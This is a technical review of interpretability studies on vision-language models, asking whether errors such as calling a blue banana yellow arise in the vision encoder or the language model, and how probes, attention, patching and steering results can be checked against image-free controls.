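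Zhao and colleagues found that the average score fell from 0.39 in the first half of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions to 0.07 in the second half, and from 1.13 to 0.41 in Shikra's. They interpret this as visual grounding weakening as the text grows. That may explain some of the drop, but scores would also fall if later words repeated or followed from facts the model had already taken from the picture. Rescoring the later sentences without the earlier ones would help separate these explanations.

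For a third model, InstructBLIP, the scores were close to zero throughout. Yet in the same study it correctly answered 82 to 89% of POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects, compared with about 50% for guessing, so it can use images. Zhao and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores to its connector, which uses learned vectors to extract information from the encoder's output. Whatever the exact cause, a near-zero score can reflect how a model is built rather than a failure to use the image.

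### Attention as evidence of looking

Calculating the score takes at least one extra run of the model, so many researchers instead use attention weights, which the model computes anyway. At each position, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it can draw on. The Prelim Attention Score, developed by Hoang-Xuan and colleagues, adds up the weight that an object word gives to the words the model has already written (the "prelim") and averages it over the heads of the first layer. They reason that a model is more likely to invent things when it relies on its own text rather than the picture.

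Its AUROC of 0.850 is the highest in the table, but why it works is less certain. On COCO, first-layer attention to the earlier words scored 0.848, attention to the instruction 0.847 and attention to the start marker 0.835. All three did better than attention to the image (0.821), even though the start marker contains nothing about the picture or the description. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues point out that the attention weights must sum to 1, so these measures are not independent. The length of the text probably also affects the result, since each new word adds a position to the earlier text and invented objects tend to come late. Comparing real and invented objects at the same position would show how much of the result is not due to length.

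Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for attention to the image in *HaloProbe*. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) had reported that real objects receive significantly more image attention than invented ones in layers 5 to 18. Zohrabi and colleagues examined the same layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 photographs and found the same overall gap, but at most individual positions, invented objects received at least as much attention as real ones.

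A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose attention to the image is 0.30 for real objects and 0.32 for invented ones when the word comes early, and 0.10 and 0.12 when it comes late. If 80% of real objects come early and 80% of invented ones come late, the averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones. Attention to the image is then higher for invented objects at each position but lower overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

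In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the later layers where object words attend most to the image. Attention to the image was nearly the same for real and invented objects. The paper's supplement reports no significant difference in any of the four models examined.

The content of the image tokens the model attended to was more informative than the amount of attention. Wang and colleagues took the three image tokens that received the most attention and used the logit lens to find the word most strongly associated with each. When the model correctly mentioned a suitcase, these words included fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it invented a cell phone, none of the words matched. Flagging objects with no matching word gave an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged objects that were invented with the share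 of invented objects that were flagged, of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for a measure based on the amount of attention. The score fell to 0.70 on Qwen2-VL-7B, where the logit lens gives meaningful words only in the last one or two layers.

The spread of attention may also help, but the findings differ. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports diffuse attention for invented objects and concentrated attention for real ones. *VOPE* (2025) describes an invented "bowl" with attention focused on another object. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) found both patterns among invented objects, so concentrated attention is weak evidence that an object is there.

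Some of those spots are unrelated to the picture's content. When Chen and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention during the first question of 200 conversations, the top-ranked spot was the first one in the image sequence in 152 of them. When they flipped the pictures, the spot stayed at the same position instead of moving with the content. Spots with more attention were also slightly less useful for later answers (a correlation of −0.103).

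A model can also depend on the image without attending to it while it writes. When Osaka and colleagues asked for an answer with no written reasoning, blocking the answer's attention to the image did not lower accuracy, but blocking the question's attention to the image did, at least in the earlier layers. The visual information had reached the question's states before the answer began, so a map of the answer's attention would not have shown the model's dependence on the image.

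### Why dependence is not truth

An image can lead a model to produce a false word as well as a true one. In one example from *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, a model mentions a nonexistent baseball glove while attending to the baseball. If the ball raises the probability of "glove" from 0.02 to 0.40, the word scores 3.0 nats, even though the image contains no glove.

Wang and colleagues estimated how common such errors are by covering the patches that had received the most attention and having LLaVA-1.5-7B write a new description. They attributed an invented object to a misread patch if it disappeared from the new description, and to the language prior if it remained. Misread patches accounted for about twice as many errors as the language prior. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, which added mild noise to the picture instead, attributes an even larger share to misleading visual evidence, 80%, and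 8.6% to the language prior.

The two-to-one ratio may overstate misreading, because any change to the picture can substantially change a long description. In one of the published examples, covering the patches linked to an invented bicycle removed both the bicycle and a parked car from the description. Covering random patches of the same size would show how often an object disappears by chance.

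A word can get the same score whether it is true or false. "Bowl" could score 3.4 because of a real bowl or because of a round, shiny patch that looks like one. "Yellow" could score 0.18 with an ordinary banana or with one in a black-and-white photograph, where the shape alone makes the colour slightly more likely. Someone checking a description should therefore look for specific details with low scores, which the text could have supplied, and also check the high-scoring ones against the picture.

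## Finding whether the encoder or the language model lost the evidence

When a model calls a blue banana yellow, either the vision encoder failed to capture the colour or the language model did not use it. Both failures produce the same answer, but they need different remedies. A better encoder supplies missing evidence, but may do little when the language model already receives the evidence and does not use it.

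An investigator with access to the internal states can compare the model's answers with the predictions of probes at successive points. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes on the outputs of the encoder, the connector and the language model's layers. If a probe on the encoder's output names the colour correctly and the model does not, the encoder probably kept the evidence, although this doesn't prove that the model uses it. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because a simple classifier can miss information that a larger network could extract.

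### The case against the encoder

In the standard design, the language model cannot recover a detail that the encoder dropped. In 2024, Tong and colleagues collected pairs of pictures that people can easily tell apart but that CLIP, the encoder in many vision-language models, turns into almost identical vectors. Vision-language models did poorly on questions about the differences. However, CLIP's similarity score compares one summary vector per picture, while a vision-language model usually receives hundreds of patch vectors, which may still differ.

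Swapping encoders is a more direct test. *TuringViT* (2026) compares several encoders under the same vision-language training. The paper's own encoder helped most on tasks that depend heavily on the quality of the visual representation, so the choice of encoder matters. But a new encoder can also help by presenting the same information in a form that the language model can use more easily.

Language models can also make up for a weak encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, switched off parts of self-attention in three models built on CLIP. They found that CLIP's vectors already contained information about meaning that the language model could use directly. When they reduced the context in those vectors, the language model largely recovered the lost performance. A weak encoder therefore does not necessarily lead to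 a wrong answer, and the two accounts can both be true of one model.

### Probes that do better than the model

Most of the evidence that the language model lost the visual information comes from probes that succeed on tasks the full model fails. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) gave four leading models of the time seven simple tasks with lines, circles and letters. The models averaged 58.07% overall, with 86.70% on whether two circles overlap or touch and 56.84% on how many times two lines cross. The researchers then trained linear probes for those two tasks on the encoders of two small downloadable models, and the probes scored at least 99.47%.

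That comparison favours the probes, which learned from thousands of labelled pictures while the models answered without practice. The researchers also could not probe the commercial models. Their other results point to both kinds of fault. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five overlapping circles, it answered "5" in 99.74% of cases, probably because the Olympic logo has five rings. Most models also did better when the researchers moved the shapes apart, as we would expect if the models' vision were blurry.

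Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, gave the language model some practice too. They used six visual tasks, such as judging depth and finding the same point in two pictures. Models that answered in words often scored near chance, although a direct readout of their encoders did well. Fu and colleagues tested three explanations:

- The information might fade inside the model. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder readout, so it did not.
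- The prompt might be at fault. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little.
- The language model might not be using what it had. The researchers trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, and training the language model raised accuracy most.

Training the language model also did the most to reduce its bias towards particular answer options. Because the encoder stayed the same, the added accuracy must have come from information the encoder was already passing on, or from better guessing. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the language model is usually the largest component and has the most room to learn a new task. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also finds usable visual information after the encoder, and reports that the language model refines it.

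### Angles without words

In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) used a task with no objects to recognise. They drew surfaces covered in random dots and folded into a ridge or a valley, then asked models how steeply the surfaces slanted. Only the changing size and shape of the dots reveals the angle. People underestimate it, but their estimates rise steadily with the true slant. The models repeated the same few numbers, mostly 0 and ±45 degrees, whatever the picture showed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave only three different values for 400 test pictures.

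The researchers then averaged the image tokens entering the language model into one vector per picture and fitted a linear regression to 2,000 labelled examples. On the test pictures, the regression explained 83 to 89% of the variation in slant for three models. It predicted more than 330 different angles, with an average error of 10 to 15 degrees.

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the regression's average error was 14.5 degrees. Training the model itself on labelled pictures cut its error from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees. That training adjusted the layers that combine vision and language, so the image tokens had probably held more information about slant than the regression recovered from the averaged vector. The trained model's answers still bunched around certain angles.

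Zhang and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in turning a continuous quantity into text. Training rewards the model for predicting the right digits but doesn't directly reward a close number. Round numbers are also common in ordinary writing. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites a related result that places the difficulty of counting in the step from visual information to number words. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models compare things better when they have names, although probes find enough information whether or not the things are named. Teaching models invented names for new shapes closed much of the gap.

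The slant study's evidence from Chameleon is weaker. Chameleon processes pictures and words in one network, and probes recover the slant well up to layer 30 but hardly at all in the last layer. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the final step discards the geometry. But no later layer uses the last layer's states at the image positions, so a loss there cannot affect the answer.

### How often each fault occurs in ordinary photographs

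Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated the share of errors due to each fault. Using 6,074 photographs, they asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour, material or shape of an object. For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the image tokens covering the object and checked at every layer whether the correct word, such as "red", ranked above the alternatives. One classifier used these ranks to detect whether the evidence was present, and another checked for the object itself. Together, the classifiers found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

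Classifiers make mistakes, so the researchers also calculated how large the encoder's share could be. They added noise to the object and counted how often the classifiers then found no evidence. They assumed that the classifiers miss at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as they do with the added noise. Then, among the model's errors:

share with evidence truly absent ≤ share with none detected ÷ share with none detected after adding noise

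The classifiers detected no evidence in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors. The published bound implies that noise raised this share to about 69%. Dividing 15.6 by 69 shows that the encoder was at fault in at most about 22.5% of LLaVA's errors. The limit for Qwen is 39%.

These limits depend on the assumption about noise, which could be wrong. An encoder can link a banana's shape to yellow even in a greyscale picture, as the work on usual colours found, so the classifier may sometimes detect an association instead of the colour shown. The researchers also told the classifier where the object was, while the model had to find it, so some of the evidence counted as "unused" may have belonged to an object the model never located.

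When Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object, they corrected 25.2% of the errors in which their classifiers had detected evidence and 12% of the others. This difference gives the diagnosis some support, but the corrections in the second group suggest that the classifiers had missed some evidence. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, 2026) reports that highlighting the regions that deep layers attend to also improves accuracy in models from four families.

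### Following "blue" and "yellow" through the layers

An investigator who shows a model a recoloured banana knows both competing words in advance and can follow their scores through the network. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did this with ten models and 493 pictures from the set that includes the blue banana. They applied the logit lens after every layer at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its next word. For each colour, they took the highest score among six forms of the word, such as "blue", "Blue" and "BLUE". The crossover is the first layer at which the colour in the picture takes a stable lead over the usual one.

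They then checked whether the evidence was weaker when the usual colour won. For each picture, they measured how far the model's internal states at a point before the crossover differed from those for the ordinary version. The ratio in the table is the average difference when the pictured colour won, divided by the average when the usual colour won. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that the model had registered less of the change when the usual colour won.

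| Model | Crossover (share of depth) | Pictured colour ahead at the end | Ratio of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 91% | 1.01 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 96% | 1.00 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 58% | 0.96 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 87% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 75% | 1.02 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 96% | 0.96 |

Across all ten models, the ratio ranged from 0.81 to 1.20. The size of the difference predicted the winner for individual pictures barely better than chance (AUROC 0.528). The probes' confidence was also about the same whichever colour won. Together, these results are the best evidence in the study that the picture's colour reached the language model even when "yellow" won. According to the study's limitations section, probes trained on specific colour labels would be a better test, since the existing ones may partly detect features that accompany recolouring.

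The study gives more prominence to two correlations across seven models. The share of pictures on which the pictured colour won correlated at 0.847 with the final gap between the two scores and at 0.198 with the strength of encoding. The first correlation is almost guaranteed to be high, because the pictured colour wins exactly when that gap is positive. The second depends on comparing distances measured in different networks, which ranged from 3.8 in LLaVA-Next to 178.6 in DeepSeek-Janus. Much of that range probably reflects the scale of each network's numbers rather than how well it encodes colour.

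Some of the apparent failures may not have been wrong answers. In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-Next, the pictured colour ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary at the final layer. These models were probably about to write another word, such as "The", so a lead for "yellow" over "blue" at that point is weak evidence of the colour they would eventually name. In the later steering experiment, InternVL2-8B gave the pictured colour for 83.6% of the test pictures before any intervention, far more than the 58% in the table.

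### What patching and steering add

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested cause and effect by patching states from yellow-banana runs into blue-banana runs, at a layer chosen from the crossover analysis, for 100 pictures in each of nine models. Replacing the states at every position changed 60 to 84% of the outputs from the pictured colour to the usual one, while replacing only the last position changed 0 to 1%. Replacing only the image-token states produced nearly the whole effect in most models, though only 70% of it in Qwen2-VL-7B, and replacing only the text-token states produced almost none. At that depth, the colour information was still mostly in the image tokens, and later layers read it from there.

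The patching experiment confirms that models use the colour in the image tokens when they answer correctly, but it doesn't show what goes wrong when they answer "yellow". It begins with a model that favours "blue" and replaces its blue picture with a yellow one, so that the picture and the prior both support "yellow". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues emphasise that none of the 900 trials moved an answer towards the altered colour, but the copied states contained no blue that could have done so.

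The researchers tried to correct the errors directly by steering. They averaged the difference between states for recoloured and ordinary pictures, then added that average at every position while the model answered. They also tried a version that adjusts selected features within the states. The largest gain on 293 test pictures was 3.8 percentage points, in InternVL2-8B, where 14 answers improved and 3 got worse. Steering worked best at early layers. At the model's crossover layer, where the lead changes, it gained at most 0.3 points, so that layer is a poor place to intervene.

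The small gains are only weak evidence against the language-model account, because an average over bananas turned blue and strawberries turned green mainly represents "recoloured" and cannot supply the particular colour an answer needs.

### When the usual colour is the right answer

Models also make the opposite mistake, naming the pictured colour when asked what colour an object *usually* is. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on 469 recoloured pictures from the same set. They asked either what colour "this strawberry here" is or what colour strawberries usually are. On the "here" question, the models were right about 86 to 96% of the time with both ordinary and recoloured pictures. On the "usually" question, they were right 92 to 96% of the time with ordinary pictures but only 17.7 to 55.7% with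 recoloured ones.

The researchers searched for the parts responsible using only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. They ran the two questions on the same picture and copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run to the other. They flagged the heads whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which made up 2.5 to 4.8% of all heads. Then they disabled the flagged heads that had promoted the answer from the run their outputs were copied from.

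| Model | "Usually" correct, recoloured picture | "Usually" answers changed by disabling heads | "Here" answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

The changed answers switched from one colour to the other. Without these heads, the models mostly reported what the picture showed, whichever question they received. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models report the picture's colour by default, and that a few heads must intervene for them to name the usual colour.

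The percentage of flagged heads is weak evidence that the mechanism is small, because the cut-off largely determines it. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the average. The disabling experiment is much stronger evidence. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, only nine of 576 heads were in the promoting group, and disabling them changed most of the "usually" answers. Disabling the flagged heads with the opposite effect changed far fewer, 0.5 to 19.2% across the models.

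The search compared two questions about one picture, so the heads it found could still be responding to the word "usually" rather than resolving a conflict between the picture and stored knowledge. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this and propose varying the question and the picture together. When they varied only the picture, they found a strongly overlapping set of heads. Disabling the heads from that second search changed 1.8 to 40.6% of the "here" answers, so the default is less robust than the main table suggests.

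The pattern extends beyond colour. The researchers repeated the search on pictures such as a snowplough clearing sand, where the competing answers were "snow" and "sand", and found most of the same promoting heads. Disabling them changed 38 to 59% of the answers based on usual knowledge and 4 to 14% of those based on the picture. These percentages are rough because there were only 17 to 33 usable pictures per model.

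### How both results can hold

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues explain why a model calls a blue banana yellow when it should say "blue". Lietzow and colleagues study the opposite error, in which the model gives the pictured colour although the question asks for the usual one. In both studies, models usually answer with the pictured colour, even in most cases where the question asks for the usual colour. Only in a minority of cases does a model follow its prior and call the blue banana yellow without being asked for the usual colour.

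A prior that is often too weak on "usually" questions can still be too strong on some plain ones. Both errors would occur in a language model that receives the object's colour in the image and has learned its usual colour, but doesn't reliably output the one the question is about. Whether the same heads cause both errors is unknown. Disabling Lietzow's heads on plain questions that a model answers wrongly with "yellow" would be a good test. If many answers changed to "blue", the two studies would be describing the same mechanism.

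Patching the last position did almost nothing in one study but worked well in the other, probably because they patched at different layers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched near the crossover, when later layers could still retrieve "blue" from the unchanged image tokens. Lietzow and colleagues got their strongest effects in the second half of the network, after much of the relevant information had reached the last position. Their two runs also shared a picture, so the image tokens did not conflict with the patch.

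### Attention and feed-forward layers

Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which transforms the state at each position separately. In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that attention gathers the visual evidence and the feed-forward parts supply the prior. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 50 POPE questions from the set whose absent objects are plausible for the scene. Using the logit lens, they measured how much each part raised the correct answer's score relative to the wrong answer's.

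| Answers | Attention, all layers | Feed-forward, all layers | Feed-forward, layers 16–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 correct | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |
| 10 wrong | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

Attention pushed the score towards the correct answer in both groups, while the feed-forward parts pushed it towards whichever answer the model gave. But the contributions add up to the change in score across the whole network, so a wrong answer normally requires a negative contribution from somewhere. The measurement also does not show that this negative contribution came from the prior. The feed-forward parts may have passed on a misreading of the picture, and they contributed more to correct answers than attention did. Running the same questions without the picture would help separate these possibilities.

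Guo and colleagues weakened the supposed source of the prior by cutting the feed-forward output at layer 18 by 60%, but accuracy on this type of question barely changed. It went from 85.1 to 85.2% on one set of photographs, from 80.4 to 79.5% on another and from 81.5 to 81.1% on a third. If this layer were the main source of prior-driven errors, accuracy would probably have improved more.

Lietzow and colleagues give the feed-forward parts a smaller role. Disabling the ones they flagged changed 74% of the "usually" answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but less than 30% in the other models. They suggest that attention heads choose the source of the answer and feed-forward parts then strengthen it. This can be consistent with Guo's figures, which add up all the heads in a layer, because a total that favours the picture could hide a few heads that favour the prior. The claim that feed-forward parts *supply*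 the prior is still tentative because it rests on ten wrong answers from one older model.

### Fine detail and larger systems

The two studies of recoloured objects use images that are easy to encode. A blue banana on a white background fills many patches with the same strong colour, and only a very poor encoder would miss it. A hairline fracture or a small digit on a meter, however, may occupy only part of one patch. The finding that the language model causes most colour errors is therefore weak evidence about what causes errors in those cases.

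Veikherman and colleagues added increasing noise to the objects in their photographs and tracked the questions that LLaVA had originally answered wrongly. The share of these questions with detectable evidence fell from 86.5% with no noise to 10.4% at the highest level, while the model's overall error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%. As the pictures degraded, the main problem shifted from the language model to evidence that was missing before the language model could use it.

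Model size also limits the conflict studies, which cover downloadable models with roughly 3 to 72 billion parameters. Only Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested models above 10 billion. Within the families they compared, larger models usually followed the picture more often on plain questions. Lietzow and colleagues found that larger models also did better on "usually" questions. Both kinds of error may therefore be rarer in the largest commercial systems, but outsiders cannot probe or patch those systems to find out which fault causes the remaining errors.

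A user of a commercial model can still investigate an error by cropping the picture to the relevant part, enlarging it, and asking the same question in a new conversation. If the answer becomes correct, the original picture probably gave the encoder too little detail. This is uncertain because cropping also removes the surroundings that may have suggested the usual answer. If the system accepts a higher resolution, enlarging the whole picture keeps those surroundings.

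## Checking that a probe or steering result depends on the image

When a linear probe identifies a property with 94% accuracy, the model's internal states contain enough information to predict that property, but the information may not have come from the image. The question "Where is the window in relation to the sink?" already suggests an answer, which a probe may pick up. A question about a banana's colour avoids this problem because its wording is the same whether the banana is yellow or blue, so a probe can't get the pictured colour from the wording. Steering can likewise raise accuracy by strengthening a good guess that doesn't depend on the image.

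### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising its training examples. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising words. They defined:

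selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the first could have got most of its score by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

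*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still defines selectivity this way, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same control label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. It is therefore better to treat a high control score as a warning than to subtract it from the probe's accuracy on the real task.

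A simpler check, often used in studies of vision-language models, is to shuffle the labels among the items, retrain the probe and test it on unseen items. This gives a baseline for guessing. But shuffling breaks the label's link to the wording as well as to the picture, so a probe that uses only the wording will still beat the baseline.

### A promising result that survived without the picture

Liao and colleagues show how misleading this can be. Their questions come from *ViewSpatial-Bench*, a benchmark for which Li, Li and colleagues (2025) inserted object names into templates and calculated the answers from 3D scans of indoor scenes. Liao's team used 1,047 questions whose answers lie on a single axis, such as left/right, and gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B two options for each. They trained probes on the model's states at the position where it chooses its answer.

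| Question | Probe (shuffled labels) | Accuracy, real picture | Accuracy, grey picture | Steering gain, real picture | Steering gain, grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% (57%) | 82.4% | 49.4% | +3 | about 0 |
| Above or below | 94.1% (63%) | 58.5% | 59.6% | +21 | +19 |
| Front or back | 77.2% (55%) | 31.4% | 45.1% | 0 or less | about 0 |

The above/below result looks like hidden knowledge only if the grey-picture columns are left out. The probe is right 94% of the time and the model only 59%. Accuracy rose to 79% after an edit that amplified the signal from 64 neurons in each of a few layers around the point where the probe worked best. Left/right accuracy barely changed, and the same edit in early layers did nothing. But the edit helped almost as much when the picture was plain grey, so nearly all of the gain must have come from something other than visual evidence.

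### The three verdicts

Comparing accuracy with the real and the grey picture gives three verdicts:

- *Grounded* means that accuracy is well above chance with the real picture and falls to about chance with the grey one. The correct answers needed the picture, as on the left/right questions.
- *Prior* means that accuracy is about the same with both pictures. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model answers above/below questions from its language prior.
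- *Inverted* means that accuracy is below chance with the real picture and returns towards chance with the grey one. The model seems to use what it sees backwards, as on the front/back questions, where reversing every answer would raise accuracy to 68.6%.

The researchers repeated the test with mismatched pictures, taken from other questions about the same axis, and all three verdicts stayed the same. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two possible answers, fell from 82.6% to 50.7% for left/right, stayed almost the same for above/below (69.8% and 68.6%) and rose from 31.6% to 45.7% for front/back.

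A conclusion about whether a model relies on the image applies only to the model and the set of questions tested. On What'sUp, a benchmark of simpler scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 99.5% of on/under questions correctly with the right picture and 47.6% with a mismatched one, so its vertical judgements on that benchmark depend on the image.

### Equal averages can hide changed answers

The "prior" verdict relies on two similar averages. The published figures imply that about 116 of the 376 above/below questions had the answer "above" and about 260 had the answer "below". From these figures we can estimate how many the model got right:

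| Correct answer | Questions | Right with real picture | Right with grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 116 | 115 | 114 |
| Below | 260 | 105 | 110 |

Anywhere from 6 to 218 answers could have changed between the two runs. If 218 changed, the picture would have a large effect on the answers without making them more accurate, and it would be wrong to attribute the answers to the language prior. Liao and colleagues do not publish an item-by-item comparison, so their averages support only the narrower conclusion that the picture does not help the model on these questions.

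One way to test whether a result depends on the image is to compare how often answers change when the image is replaced with a blank one and how often they change between two identical runs. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* reports both rates for driving decisions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed 2.1% of its decisions when it saw the same picture again and 60.4% when it saw a blank one, so the picture clearly affected its decisions. Kimi K3 changed 79.2% with the same picture and 77.1% with a blank one, so we can't tell from these changes whether it used the picture.

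### What did the 94% probe read?

Liao and colleagues attribute the probe's success to a default towards "above" that a linear probe can read, but a default that is the same for every question can't help a probe tell the questions apart. A model that always answered "above" would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 70.3% with the grey picture. By the estimate above, it answered "below" about 112 times without seeing the scene and was right about 110 times, so the wording of the questions must have helped.

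Object names are the obvious source of answers that don't depend on the image. In the published question list, *ViewSpatial Bench*, a window is "above" a sink in three different frames, and a table is "down" from a television. Anyone could guess these answers without a picture, and newer models seem to guess better. Qwen3-VL-8B had a balanced accuracy of 94.6% on above/below questions, and Liao and colleagues report that every capable model did about as well without the picture. Text alone may therefore be enough to reach the probe's 94%.

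The steering result fits this explanation too. The published gains imply that the edit raised accuracy on "below" questions from about 40% to 71% and slightly lowered it on "above" questions. If the edit had amplified a general default towards "above", the model would have answered "below" less often. The edit seems instead to have strengthened the model's expectations about particular objects.

Liao and colleagues tested the model's answers and the steering gain on grey pictures, but they did not train a probe on the states from those runs. If such a probe also reached 94%, the original probe would be no evidence that the model had extracted the answer from the picture. If it reached only 70%, the real picture would have added information that the model failed to use, which is the hidden-knowledge account they reject.

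Probes trained on an average of the image tokens scored close to the shuffled-label baseline. The paper takes this as a sign that the language model assembles the above/below signal. But the probes did just as badly on left/right questions, which the model answers from the picture, so their failure does not show that the above/below signal came from the text.

Repeated questions may also have inflated the probe scores. The same pairs of objects appear in many frames of the same scene. In six frames of one scene, for example, the sofa is to the "right" of the pillow. If the researchers split their questions at random, even the left/right probe could have learned a pair's usual answer from one frame and been tested on the same pair in another. An investigator could measure this with a control task that gives each pair of objects in a scene a random label, keeps it fixed across frames, and checks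 whether a probe can predict the labels in new frames.

Another check is to train a classifier on the question text alone, as *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) does to find benchmark questions that can be answered without their images. Some evidence already suggests that text helps on ViewSpatial-Bench. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), training InternVL3-8B on other spatial questions raised its score from 38.6% to 52.5% when the training included images and to 44.1% when it did not. Some of the text-only gain may come from learning the answer format, and the scores cover all the benchmark's tasks, not just above/below.

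Researchers can also probe the text-only model that a vision-language model was built from. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compares such pairs on written descriptions of shapes. Probes scored above chance on both kinds of model, and the scores were very similar, so a good score on the vision-language model did not show that visual training had changed how it represented the shapes.

The reverse test removes the text and keeps the picture. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), when the task text came before the picture, a probe on the image tokens learned to identify which objects the task referred to. Without the task text, the probe's accuracy stayed at chance in every layer, so the text supplied the information even though the probe decoded it from the image tokens.

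### An inverted score may come from the labels

The front/back result may come from how the benchmark defines "front", which is a simpler explanation than a model that uses depth backwards. In the published questions, a chair is "back-down" from some blinds, and the blinds are "front-up" from a box. Blinds are usually farther from the camera than a chair in the room, so the benchmark appears to use "front" for the more distant object. In everyday English, the nearer object is in front, so a model that judged depth correctly but used the everyday meaning would score below chance.

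Rewording the options as "closer" and "farther" left accuracy at 32.7%. This does not rule out reversed labels, because the new labels would also be reversed if the researchers translated "front" as "closer". On another benchmark, 3DSRBench, the same model correctly identified the object closer to the camera 72.8% of the time, compared with 49.4% when given a mismatched picture.

The results of attempts to correct the inversion are also consistent with reversed labels. Rotating the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B raised its front/back accuracy from 21.4% to 77.1%, but reversing all its answers would have given 78.6%. Liao and colleagues suspect a conflict of conventions, though they think the model learned it. Either way, the model's answers depend on the picture, but a score below chance doesn't show whether the model or the labels are wrong.

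### What a steering test can show

Liao and colleagues write in the main text that they chose the steering strength on separate validation data, but in the appendix they report trying different strengths on the evaluation questions. Doing so may have inflated the gains of 21 and 19 points. This matters less for the comparison between the two gains, since both used the same strength.

Removing the steering direction from the model's states lowered above/below accuracy from 58.5% to 50.0%, while removing a random direction barely changed it (58.6%). Removing the direction that the probe used lowered accuracy only to 57.7%, so the direction that best predicted the answer had little influence on the answer the model gave.

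Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, averaged a model's states at the object's name for each quarter of the picture, then added the difference between two averages to steer the answer towards a chosen quarter. Their score is the share of answers that moved there, minus the share that did so with random directions of the same length. With the original pictures, the score was 0.156 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.168 for LLaVA-OneVision. With grey pictures, it fell to within about 0.04 of zero.

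Wang and Xu conclude that their direction depends on the image, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The grey test used only 20 examples per quarter. A model may also have a strong default answer when the picture is grey, which would make the model harder to steer regardless of what the direction represents. Liao's comparison is easier to interpret because it measures gains in accuracy. If an edit makes answers more accurate without a picture, the improvement can't come from visual evidence.

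In a separate test, the score for left/right was 0.21 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 in LLaVA-OneVision. For above/below, it was 0.06 and −0.01, respectively. The weak effect on above/below fits Liao's finding that the picture contributes little to those answers.

### A gap that survived better checks

Probes often have unfair advantages over the models they examine. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang removed two of them. The questions show a marked point in one picture and four lettered candidates in another, and ask which candidate matches. An earlier study gave its probe the locations of these points, which the model has to find for itself. When the matching shapes are exact copies, a probe given the locations scores close to 100% on the vision encoder's output because the pixels are identical. Zhang's main probe used only the states at the position where the model answers.

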